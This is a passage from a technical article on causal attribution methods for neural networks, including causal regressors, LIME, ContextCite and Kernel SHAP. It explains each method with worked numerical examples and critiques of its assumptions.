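The algorithm takes the means and covariances of the other inputs from the training data, since setting xᵢ does not change them. Because xᵢ is now constant, the algorithm puts zeros in its row and column of the covariance matrix. Keeping the original values would retain correlations that the intervention removes.

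In the office example, setting the complaints to α gives μ = (α, 0) and f(μ) = 0, but the true average is 2/3. The only nonzero entry of the Hessian is 2, for the temperature with itself, and the variance of the temperature is 2/3. The correction is therefore ½ × 2 × 2/3 = 2/3, which brings the result to the true average. Setting the temperature to α instead makes its variance zero, and the formula gives α². Both results are exact because the function is quadratic.

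The Hessian is slow to compute for inputs as large as images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid computing it by shifting the average input slightly along the main directions in which the data vary and measuring the curvature of the output. For a network that reads handwritten digits, this reduced the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

The expansion assumes that the network is smooth, and many are not. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Unless the output layer adds curvature, the formula then just runs the network once on the average row. Suppose a lender has three conditions, each of which 40% of applicants meet independently of the others, and its network computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). If x₁ is set to 1, the network approves the 16% of applicants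 who meet the other two conditions, so the average causal effect is 0.16. The formula evaluates the network at (1, 0.4, 0.4), where the output is 0, and so gives an effect of 0, while averaging the network's output over the rows would give the correct 0.16.

The last step is to calculate the average output at evenly spaced values of α and fit a polynomial to the results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call these polynomials causal regressors. They choose each polynomial's degree with a Bayesian procedure and integrate the polynomial to get the baseline. They also suggest using the variance from the fit to decide whether to try more values of α. This variance measures how well the polynomial matches the calculated averages, but it cannot be used to detect an error in the Taylor expansion.

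Causal regressors are also regressions, but the 2019 objection does not apply to them because the explainer chose every value of α. The objection also would not apply to a straight line fitted to the same averages.

### The experiments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues first trained a small ReLU network on the Iris data, which contain four measurements of flowers from three species. The causal regressors showed that small petals raise the network's score for one species, medium petals for another and large petals for the third. A decision tree trained on the same flowers divides them at similar petal widths. This agreement is reassuring, but the tree only shows how the species differ and can't confirm which measurements the network relies on.

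Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked causal attributions against a network's own behavior in an experiment with simulated sequences. The first three numbers in each sequence were all close to 1 or all close to −1, depending on its class, and the rest were noise. A recurrent network with one hidden unit learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy. The causal attribution of the third number was zero, even though all three numbers indicated the class. The researchers then replaced one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences. This changed 1,956 predictions for the first number, 9 for the second, and none for the third. The attribution of zero was therefore correct, because the network had learned to ignore the third number.

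The match is weaker for the other two numbers. In the sequence shown, the second number has a larger attribution (0.72) than the first (0.48), although replacing it hardly ever changed a prediction. A likely reason is that the Taylor expansion starts from the average sequence. Half of the sequences begin near 1 and half near −1, so the average begins near 0, unlike any real sequence. At that point, a single number can easily change the output. The replacement test leaves two of the three informative numbers in place, and the network can often classify the sequence from what remains.

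For the third data set, which came from aircraft, a recurrent network learned to predict a flight's path. The network reuses each output as its next input, so setting an early input changes the means and covariances of later inputs, and they no longer match the training data. The algorithm therefore sets the input in every training flight, runs the network forward, and calculates the means and covariances from these simulated flights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied this to a landing on a slippery runway where the pilot could not brake in time. The method attributed sideways acceleration one minute after touchdown to acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds, which agrees with the flight recorder report. A normal flight showed no such pattern. However, the evidence is a single accident, and the comparison was made by eye. The report also describes what happened to the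 aircraft, which the network may not have learned.

The last experiment used an image decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a digit. Ten of these numbers select the digit and ten control its style. The attributions showed that one style number rotates the digit, another changes its size, and the rest have no visible effect. Pictures generated with different settings confirmed this. This experiment averaged over random samples instead of using the Taylor expansion, because the distribution of the decoder's inputs is known.

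The paper compares causal attributions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. In the sequence experiment, Integrated Gradients wrongly gave the third number a positive weight. None of the experiments includes a linear surrogate, so the objection to surrogates rests on the argument in the appendix. The simulated sequences would have been a good test, because a hidden cause, the class, makes the first three inputs strongly correlated.

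Chattopadhyay and colleagues also criticise Integrated Gradients with the function y = ab. From a baseline of a = b = 2, the method attributes about 3.5 to a when the input is (3, 5) and about 51 when it is (3, 100). They call this misleading because a is 3 both times. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, and someone explaining a single prediction may well want the attribution of a to reflect that. An average causal effect removes the dependence on b by design, so it suits questions about how the network behaves over a whole population.

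### When one input causes another

Suppose a network predicts pay, in thousands of dollars, from whether people have a degree and whether their job is senior. Its outputs are:

| | Junior job | Senior job |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 20 | 26 |
| Degree | 24 | 35 |

Half of the people have degrees, and nothing influences both degrees and jobs. A degree raises the chance of having a senior job from 20% to 80%.

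Reddy and colleagues define three effects for this situation. The *total effect* is the average output when everyone has a degree minus the average when nobody does, with jobs allowed to change accordingly. With degrees the average is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 35 = 32.8, and without them it is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 26 = 21.2, so the total effect is 11.6.

The *direct effect* is the change in the average when everyone has a degree but keeps the job they would have had without one. The average is then 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 35 = 26.2, so the direct effect is 26.2 − 21.2 = 5. The *indirect effect* is the change in the average when nobody has a degree but everyone has the job they would have had with one. The average is then 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 26 = 24.8, so the indirect effect is 24.8 − 21.2 = 3.6.

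The total effect here is 3 more than the sum of the direct and indirect effects (5 + 3.6 = 8.6), although Reddy and colleagues describe it as equal to that sum. The difference arises because this network predicts an extra 5 for people who have both a degree and a senior job, and a degree moves 60% of people into such jobs. The total effect equals the sum when the network has no interactions.

Controlling for the job gives a different effect, 6.5, because the degree adds 4 for people in junior jobs and 9 for people in senior jobs, and half of the people are in each. The 2019 method would also give 6.5 if the explainer averaged over the rows, and so would a linear surrogate with both inputs. A regression on the degree alone gives the total effect, 11.6, just as leaving out savings gave the total effect of income when savings was a mediator.

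Direct effects also depend on which mediators an analyst includes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier of photographs of people. Youth affects the picture partly through hair colour and glasses. The entire effect of youth counts as direct if the analyst's causal model contains only youth, but none of it does if the causal model includes every visible feature through which youth acts. The total effect on the classifier is the same in all these causal models.

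An ordinary network has no indirect effects, so the calculation of 11.6 needed a separate causal model of how jobs respond to degrees. Reddy and colleagues build the causal model into the network by adding connections from each input to the inputs it affects. Training alternates between two phases. The first adjusts everything except the new connections. The second supplies only the inputs that no other input affects, uses the new connections to generate the rest, and penalises differences between the generated and real values. In a test on simulated data, the average error in the total effects was 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the 2019 method. The error fell most, from 0.09 to 0.04, for an input that affects the outcome only through other inputs. The test compared the estimates with the true effects on the outcome, so it shows that the new network learned the world's structure better, which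 is a different task from explaining an existing network.

### Causal Shapley values are not average causal effects

Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each input adds to every group of the others. The causal version uses interventions to set the inputs in each group. Reddy and colleagues point out that these causal Shapley values still differ from the effect given by backdoor adjustment, where the explainer sets only one input.

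In the pay network, the average prediction over everyone is 27. Giving everyone a degree raises it to 32.8, an effect of 5.8. For a person with a degree and a senior job, the causal Shapley value of the degree is the mean of this effect and the effect of giving everyone a degree when everyone already has a senior job. In that second case the average prediction rises from 30.5 to 35, an effect of 4.5, so the Shapley value is 5.15, compared with 5.8 for setting the degree alone.

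Both numbers are correct. The Shapley values of the degree and the job add up to 8, the gap between this person's prediction of 35 and the average of 27. Average causal effects need not add up to any particular total. But it would be wrong to read 5.15 as the change to expect from giving people degrees.

### Training a network to have given effects

Before Reddy and colleagues added connections between inputs, some of the same researchers had tried to correct a network's effects during training. In *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022) start from what an expert knows about an input's effect, for instance that it is zero or that it always rises. They turn this knowledge into a curve and penalise the network when its slope in that input differs from the curve's. An expert can specify the total effect or either of two direct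 effects. In the pay example, the two direct effects are 6.5, which averages over everyone's actual jobs, and 5, which uses the jobs people would have without a degree.

In a test on data simulated from a causal model of grape growing, where potassium has no direct effect on yield, a normally trained network still learned a direct effect for potassium, with an average error of 0.216. Adding the penalty reduced this error to zero and lowered accuracy only from 82.95% to 82.60%. Two networks can therefore predict almost equally well but respond very differently to the same input.

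### Recent methods for dependent inputs

Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda (2025), in *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, present a different method, CENNET. It examines the units in the last hidden layer, whose weighted sum gives the output. For each unit, a causal discovery algorithm searches the training data for inputs that remain associated with the unit no matter which other variables the algorithm controls for. CENNET discards the rest as indirect or spurious. It then ranks single inputs and combinations of inputs by how much information they give about each unit's value and how much that unit adds to the output.

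Isozaki and colleagues compared CENNET with LIME and three other tools on data simulated from four causal models built by experts. They scored each tool by the average rank it gave to the true direct causes of the predicted variable. CENNET did best in seven of ten settings, some by a wide margin, but in one of the others it gave the true causes an average rank of 28, compared with 7 for LIME. This score rewards a tool for finding the causes of the outcome, so a tool would score worse for revealing that the network relied on an input that is not a cause. Inferring which inputs affect a hidden unit from observed associations is also odd, because anyone with access to the unit can change an input and measure the effect.

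Another approach identifies which inputs caused one particular prediction. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. Under this definition, a set of inputs is a cause if changing them would change the prediction, possibly while some other inputs are held at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set is enough. The remaining inputs respond to the change according to a given causal model.

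In their example, a network rates a loan applicant with high expenses and negative cash flow as high risk, with a score of 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5. Changing the expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high-risk rating. Changing only the cash flow doesn't change the rating, because in the causal model this applicant would then have unsecured debts, which keep the score high. If the debts are held at their actual value of none, changing the cash flow does change the rating, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

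Strobel and colleagues then explained a network that selects households in the US food assistance programme for checks on benefit errors. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of these were spurious under their causal model. Changing the value of a spurious cause on its own may still alter the network's decision. Such a cause is of little use to the household, whose circumstances cannot change in that way, but a programmer checking the network would want to know about it. The method needs yes-or-no inputs and a known causal model, and it handled up to 28 variables within its limit of three minutes per case.

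Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, divide a prediction among the arrows of the causal graph by changing the value one input passes along a single arrow. In the pay example, they could set the network's degree input to show that a person has a degree, while keeping her job as it would be if she had none. They say they aim to explain individual predictions, not to estimate effects in a population.

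*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts Integrated Gradients so that changing one input also changes the inputs it affects, and splits the attribution into direct and mediated parts. On simulated data with known effects, the new method almost perfectly ranked the inputs that no other input affects, while ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse. The new method is also fast enough for networks with thousands of genes as inputs, for which causal Shapley values take too long to compute.

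The method can credit an input that the network never uses if that input affects one the network does use. Michiels and colleagues accept this and describe their method as true to the data, not to the model, and unsuitable for finding a network's quirks. The method also depends on the causal graph. In their tests, adding false arrows did little harm, but removing or reversing true ones made the results worse. If the graph omits a common cause of two inputs, the method counts that cause's influence as part of an input's direct effect.

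## LIME: a regression on inputs the explainer has altered

LIME is one of the most popular methods for fitting a linear surrogate, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues direct their 2019 objection at it by name. LIME makes hundreds or thousands of randomly altered copies of one input and fits a linear formula to the network's outputs on those copies.

### The algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain single predictions of any classifier. For a photograph, it takes five steps:

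1. Split the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. For each copy, record zⱼ = 1 if patch j is intact and zⱼ = 0 if it is grey.
3. Run the network on every copy and note its output, such as the probability of "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight π, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
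5. Fit a linear formula to the outputs, with the z's as its variables.

The last step looks for the coefficients that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − b₀ − b₁zᵢ₁ − … − b_d zᵢ_d )²

where π = exp(−D²/σ²), D is the distance between the copy and the original, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Nobody wants to read dozens of coefficients, so Ribeiro and colleagues first use the Lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. They keep a fixed number of patches, often ten, and refit those by least squares.

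For text, the pieces are the distinct words, and switching a word off deletes every occurrence of it. Tables have no obvious equivalent of grey, so LIME divides each column into ranges and moves values from one range to another.

### Random switching as an experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. The animal and the background are perfectly associated in those photographs, so overlap fails, and no regression on what the photographs contain could separate their effects on the classifier's output. LIME can separate them by greying out the snow in one photograph and leaving the animal in place.

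LIME chooses at random which patches stay, so nothing that makes snow and wolves go together can influence zⱼ. The confounding in the training data affects what the network learned, but it cannot bias LIME's measurement of what the network does. Of 27 people shown the classifier's predictions, 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

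Chattopadhyay and colleagues come close to conceding this point. They describe methods that alter an input as special cases of an individual causal effect, which is the output after one input has been set to a new value minus the output for the same case without the change. LIME's regression averages many such differences. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, studied the version of LIME that tosses a fair coin for each patch. They prove that with many samples and a large bandwidth, so that all copies count about equally, the coefficients approach a limit that simplifies to

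bⱼ = E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f | zⱼ = 0]

This is the unadjusted difference in averages that a randomised drug trial reports.

Altering several pieces at once also reveals effects that single changes miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of these words on average. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

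### An average over LIME's own samples

Suppose a network outputs 1 if two patches are both intact and 0 otherwise, and LIME keeps each patch with probability q. Greying out patch 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0 in copies that still have patch 2 and does nothing in the rest. A fraction q of the copies still have patch 2, so

b₁ = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

When LIME keeps each patch with probability 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5. For the same network and photograph, it would be 0.9 if LIME kept 90% of the patches and 0.1 if it kept 10%. Each coefficient is an average causal effect, but only over the altered images that LIME generates.

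The coefficients also leave out how the patches combine. Three quite different networks get the same pair when LIME tosses fair coins:

| Network's output | Fall in output if only patch 1 goes grey | LIME's coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if both patches are intact | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 if either patch is intact | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Half the number of intact patches | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Only the constant b₀ differs (−0.25, 0.25 and 0), and LIME's usual display, which highlights the patches with the largest coefficients, does not show it.

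The closeness weights are meant to make the explanation local, and they would do so for a photograph with just two patches. The default weights are 1 for the intact photograph, 0.50 for a copy with one grey patch and 0.0003 for a copy with two. The last copy therefore has almost no effect on the regression, and the coefficients become 0.999 for the network that needs both patches and 0.001 for the network that needs only one of them. These are almost exactly the effects of greying out one patch.

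Real photographs have more patches, about 60 on average in a sample of Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs. With 60 fair coins, around 30 patches go grey in a typical copy, and fewer than one copy in 10,000 has 15 or fewer grey patches. By default LIME makes only 1,000 copies of an image, so there are hardly any close copies to weight heavily. The weights therefore raise the coefficient for the network that needs both patches only from 0.50 to about 0.51. In practice, the "local" explanation of a photograph describes how the network behaves when about half of the patches are grey.

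If a network needs p patches at once, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, which Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed by running LIME on a simple shape detector. The text version instead picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. For long texts and equal weights, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) gives coefficients of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The last column below adds the default closeness weights, which matter more for text because many copies have lost only a few words.

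| Pieces the network needs at once | Fall in output if one goes | Image sampling | Text sampling | Text sampling, default weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

A coefficient can be small because a piece of the input hardly matters or because it matters only in combination with several others. Splitting a photograph into smaller patches also lowers the coefficients, because the same shape then covers more patches. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the coefficient halves even if only a sliver of the shape falls into a second patch.

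### What LIME gives for simple networks

In a linear network, a given change to an input has the same effect whatever the values of the other inputs. LIME should therefore recover that effect, and it does, up to factors that differ between images, text and tables.

*Images.* If the network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, the coefficient of a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of

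weight × (original brightness − replacement brightness)

This is exactly what the patch contributes compared with its replacement. The bandwidth makes no difference.

Many text classifiers represent a document by TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare in other documents. For a linear classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau find that LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's weight for the word and the word's TF-IDF value. The factor is above 1 because the classifier rescales each document's TF-IDF vector to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. The derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth, but its result closely matched 100 runs at the default settings. The factor is the same for every word, so it does not change the words' ranking.

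*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME, using a slightly simplified version for tabular data. For a linear network, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative, the slope of the output in that input with the others held fixed. Inputs that the network ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the factor of proportionality differs between inputs. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, the coefficients were 11.4 and −4.1, although both inputs affect the output equally strongly. Reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 made the coefficient of x₂ vanish.

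The standard version for tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse, cuts each column into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. For every sample it draws a bin for each column separately, then a value within that bin. The variable zⱼ is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the case being explained. Because LIME draws the columns separately, the samples keep no trace of the correlations between them. For a linear network the coefficient is

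bⱼ = network's weight × (average of the case's own bin − mean of the other bins' averages)

If income x₁ in the first lender's function, 2x₁ + 3x₂, is spread evenly from −10 to 10, the four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An applicant with an income of 1 is in the third bin, and the other three average −0.83, so her income coefficient is 2 × (2.5 + 0.83) = 6.7. The correlation between income and savings among real applicants does not affect this number. An applicant with an income of −1 gets −6.7, although the lender rewards income in both cases. The negative sign correctly shows that being in this applicant's income range is worse than being in another one, but someone who read the coefficient as a slope would think that the lender penalises income.

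With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Both applicants are now in the middle bin, which averages 0. The other four together also average 0, so the coefficient of income is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same cancellation in an experiment with ten inputs by changing the number of bins from four to five.

Binning does help with curves, such as the office network's squared temperature, which the ordinary regression failed to capture. With one bin for each of the three temperatures, LIME compares the output at today's temperature with the average at the other two. The coefficient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on a cold or hot day and 0 − 1 = −1 when the temperature is right. The coefficient on complaints is zero because LIME draws them independently of the temperature.

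Binned averages can mislead when inputs interact. Suppose a bank offers a premium card only to people in the top quarter for both income and savings. A customer with a high income and almost no savings would not get the card at any income. LIME still gives her income a coefficient of 0.25, or slightly less with closeness weights, because her savings are in the top bin in a quarter of its samples. When Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain decision trees, they found that it gave an input a nonzero coefficient even where the function was flat around the case. They expect these artefacts to be less visible when there are many inputs.

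The closeness weights do little to prevent this. At the default bandwidth that Garreau and von Luxburg describe, a sample with every input moved out of its bin still gets about half the weight of a sample with none moved. A smaller bandwidth makes the explanation more local but less stable, and it can reverse the signs of coefficients. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

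Much less is known about deep networks, for which nobody has a formula for the right answer. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. For a network with one hidden layer, the two methods' top five patches were almost always the same, with an overlap of 0.99, where 1 means identical. For InceptionV3, a large image classifier, the overlap was 0.35, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. The methods may disagree because they average over different altered images, so this comparison cannot show which one is wrong.

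### How dependence returns

Flipping a fair coin for each piece makes the pieces independent, but not every version of LIME does this. In the text version, the number of deletions is a common cause of every word's absence. If one word is missing, LIME has probably deleted many, so others are likely to be missing too. In a long text, the correlation between the presence of any two words is about 1/3.

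As with income and savings, this does no harm to a linear network if all the words are in the regression. The harm comes from keeping only a few words. Suppose a review has 40 distinct words, each of which raises the score by 0.02, and LIME keeps ten of them. The omitted-variable formula applies with 30 missing variables. Regressing a missing word on the ten that remain gives each of those a slope of 1/12, so each kept word gets a coefficient of

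0.02 + 30 × 0.02 × 1/12 = 0.07

This is more than three times its effect. The default closeness weights reduce it only to about 0.06. Tossing a coin to decide whether to remove each word would eliminate the bias, and so would reporting the ten largest coefficients from a regression on all 40 words.

Closeness weights can also make inputs dependent on each other. In the photograph with two patches, the copy with both patches greyed gets almost no weight, so after weighting, a grey patch 1 almost always comes with an intact patch 2. The weights for tables avoid this problem because they are a product of one factor for each input, which leaves the inputs independent.

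Penalties shrink coefficients as well as removing them. The standard software applies a mild penalty to the squares of the coefficients by default. Garreau and von Luxburg found that this penalty made no visible difference with 5,000 samples, but that making it a thousand times larger pulled every coefficient noticeably towards zero.

The 2019 objection is strongest against a descendant of LIME that Chattopadhyay and colleagues also name. In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) wanted to explain translation systems without feeding them sentences with missing words. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. Adding random noise to those numbers produces variations on the sentence. For each word of the translation,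 they then fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether that word appears, based on which of the original English words are still present.

The explainer randomises the autoencoder's compressed code rather than the words themselves. The autoencoder learned from ordinary English which words go together, and it changes them together. For example, it turned "Students said they looked forward to his class" into "Producers said they looked forward to his cities", changing two nouns at once. The compressed code is therefore a common cause of several changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola include all the original words in the regression, but this blocks only part of the path, because the regression includes whether "class" has gone but not whether "cities" or "history" replaced it, and the new word also affects the translation. If two words always disappear together, overlap fails. Alvarez-Melis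 and Jaakkola partly allow for this by estimating the uncertainty of each coefficient and reporting groups of related words.

The method still passed a test with a known answer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a translator on about a million sentence pairs, after adding "However" to the English side of about 6,000 pairs whose French used the informal "tu". Using their method, they found a strong link between "However" and the informal French words. When they deleted "However" from the input sentence, the translator switched to the formal register. The deletion is better evidence of an effect than the regression coefficient, and it took only one run of the translator.

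### What greying out a piece means

LIME's coefficients depend on the value that stands for "absent". Suppose a linear network's weights for the pixels in a patch add up to 2, and each of those pixels has a brightness of 0.9. Replacing the patch with black (0) gives a coefficient of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and replacing it with mid-grey (0.5) gives 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. By default, LIME's image software replaces each patch with its average colour, which leaves this uniform patch unchanged and gives a coefficient of 0.

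Filling each hidden patch with its average colour could have spoiled the test with the wolves. A patch of clean snow is nearly uniform, so its average colour is still white, and a network that relies on white ground would hardly react to the change. Filling patches with black can fail in the same way. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiment with a handwritten digit, a patch in the corner got a coefficient of zero, even though the network's weights there were large, because the patch was already black.

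These coefficients all correctly measure effects on the output, but people seldom want to know what would happen if part of an image were black. Someone who asks whether the snow matters probably wants to know how the network would classify the same wolf on grass. Greying out the snow can suggest an answer, but it also produces an image unlike any in the training data. Deleting words causes similar problems. Removing "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning, while removing "good" leaves a fragment.

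The choice of pieces also limits the possible interventions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so switching patches on and off cannot explain the prediction.

### Removing sentences from a language model's context

Researchers now fit similar surrogates to large language models. These models often answer questions using supplied documents, called the context, and users may want to know which passages led to an answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) treat each sentence of the context as a piece. They delete about half of the sentences at random, compute the probability of the model's original answer given the rest, and repeat. They then fit a Lasso to the log-odds of the answer, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model fitted to probabilities can predict values below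 0 or above 1.

The resulting coefficients measure how parts of the input affect the output, not whether they support what it says. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false as a result, deleting that sentence would make the false statement less likely. A search for supporting evidence would miss the sentence because it doesn't support the statement.

In one example, the language model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 runs to fit the surrogate. Ordinary least squares cannot estimate 98 coefficients from 32 runs, but the Lasso can if nearly all of them are zero. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both lowered its log-odds by about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so the linear surrogate predicted the effects of new deletions well.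 Across summarisation and question answering, the researchers found that usually only a small number of sentences mattered.

With so few runs, the presence of one sentence can be correlated with that of another by chance, even though randomisation makes them independent. Two independent columns of 32 coin tosses typically have a correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative. Among the 4,753 pairs that 98 sentences form, a dozen or more will probably have correlations stronger than 0.5. The Lasso may then attribute an important sentence's effect to another sentence that happened to be present in the same runs. Unlike error from confounding, this error shrinks as runs are added.

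Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure accuracy in two ways. First, they delete the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls, which tests the effect directly. Second, they compute the linear datamodeling score. They delete random sets of sentences, predict each result by adding up the coefficients of the remaining sentences, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities. A high score means that the surrogate orders the deletions well, but not necessarily that it captures how the sentences combine. For example, with two sentences and coefficients of 0.5 each, the score is 0.82 whether the model needs both sentences or either one is enough.

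This matters for questions that require facts from several documents, as in HotpotQA, one of the three data sets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 if two sentences are both present and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting either sentence from the full context lowers the log-odds by 4.4. But the other is already missing in half of the random samples used to fit the regression, so each sentence's coefficient is only 2.2, before any shrinkage by the Lasso. Adding a column for the product of the two sentences' indicators would give the correct effects, but 98 sentences have 4,753 such products, and the explainer has to find the few that matter.

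Deleting each sentence in turn would give its exact effect within the full context, but it would take 98 runs instead of 32. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this method as a benchmark and note that it is by definition the best way to find the single most influential sentence. For long contexts, an explainer can use the surrogate to pick a handful of sentences, then delete those individually and together.

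## Kernel SHAP: which distribution fills in the missing inputs

LIME weights its altered copies by a rule of thumb and removes inputs by greying out image patches or deleting words. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed Kernel SHAP, a similar regression that takes its weights from game theory and replaces the removed inputs with values from real cases. Few people dispute the weights, but they disagree about which real cases to use, and that choice determines whether the coefficients measure effects or associations.

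### Shapley values from a regression

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the network's output for one case and its average output. Let v(S) be the output we expect if we know only the inputs in the subset S. The Shapley value of an input is the amount it adds to v, averaged over all the orders in which we could learn the inputs. With M inputs, this is

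φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every subset S that lacks input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. With two inputs, it reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [ v(1) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(1, 2) − v(2) ]

The Shapley value is the only rule under which the values add up to the whole gap, inputs that always add the same amount get equal values, an input that never adds anything gets zero, and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game.

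Kernel SHAP gets these numbers from a weighted linear regression. Each row stands for a subset of the inputs, with zⱼ = 1 if input j is in the subset and 0 if it is missing. The regression predicts v(S) from the z's, and a row with s known inputs has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With four inputs, a subset of one or three inputs has a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two has a weight of 1/8. The formula is infinite for the empty and the full subset, so the regression has to match those two exactly. Its constant is v(none), and its coefficients add up to v(all) − v(none).

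The case of two inputs is easy to check. Both one-input subsets have a weight of 1/2, so the regression minimises

[ v(1) − v(none) − φ₁ ]² + [ v(2) − v(none) − φ₂ ]²

with φ₁ + φ₂ fixed at v(1, 2) − v(none). Substituting for φ₂ and setting the derivative to zero gives the expression for φ₁ above. Lundberg and Lee prove the result for any number of inputs. Other weights produce other coefficients, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out, and LIME's do not produce Shapley values.

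The difference can be large. If a network's output rises from 0 to 1 only when five patches of a photograph are all present, LIME gives each patch about 0.06, for a total of 0.31, while the Shapley values are 0.2 each and add up to 1. But Shapley values also average over subsets, so both methods give each of two patches 0.5 whether the network needs both patches or either one.

Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, so in practice Kernel SHAP samples them. It chooses the subsets itself, as LIME does in its random experiment, so nothing can confound the columns of the regression. Confounding can still affect the coefficients through v(S), the quantity the regression predicts.

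### Conditional and marginal averages

A network cannot run with an input missing, so v(S) has to be an average over possible values of the missing inputs. The conditional version draws them from cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal version draws them from all cases, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Suppose we know that an applicant has a high income but don't know her savings. The conditional version fills in the savings of other people with high incomes, and the marginal version fills in the savings of anybody. The two agree if income and savings are independent.

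Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional average. Because this is hard to compute, Kernel SHAP assumes the inputs are independent and approximates it with the marginal average. Other researchers then wrote software to estimate the conditional average more accurately. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected that this was no improvement, because SHAP values should have been defined by the marginal average in the first place.

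Their example is a network that computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half of the time. To explain the output for the case (1, 1), we need four values of v:

| Known inputs | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is missing. Every case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the conditional average is 1. The marginal version draws x₁ from all cases and gets 0.5. The Shapley values of x₂ are therefore

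conditional: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 1/4

marginal: ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

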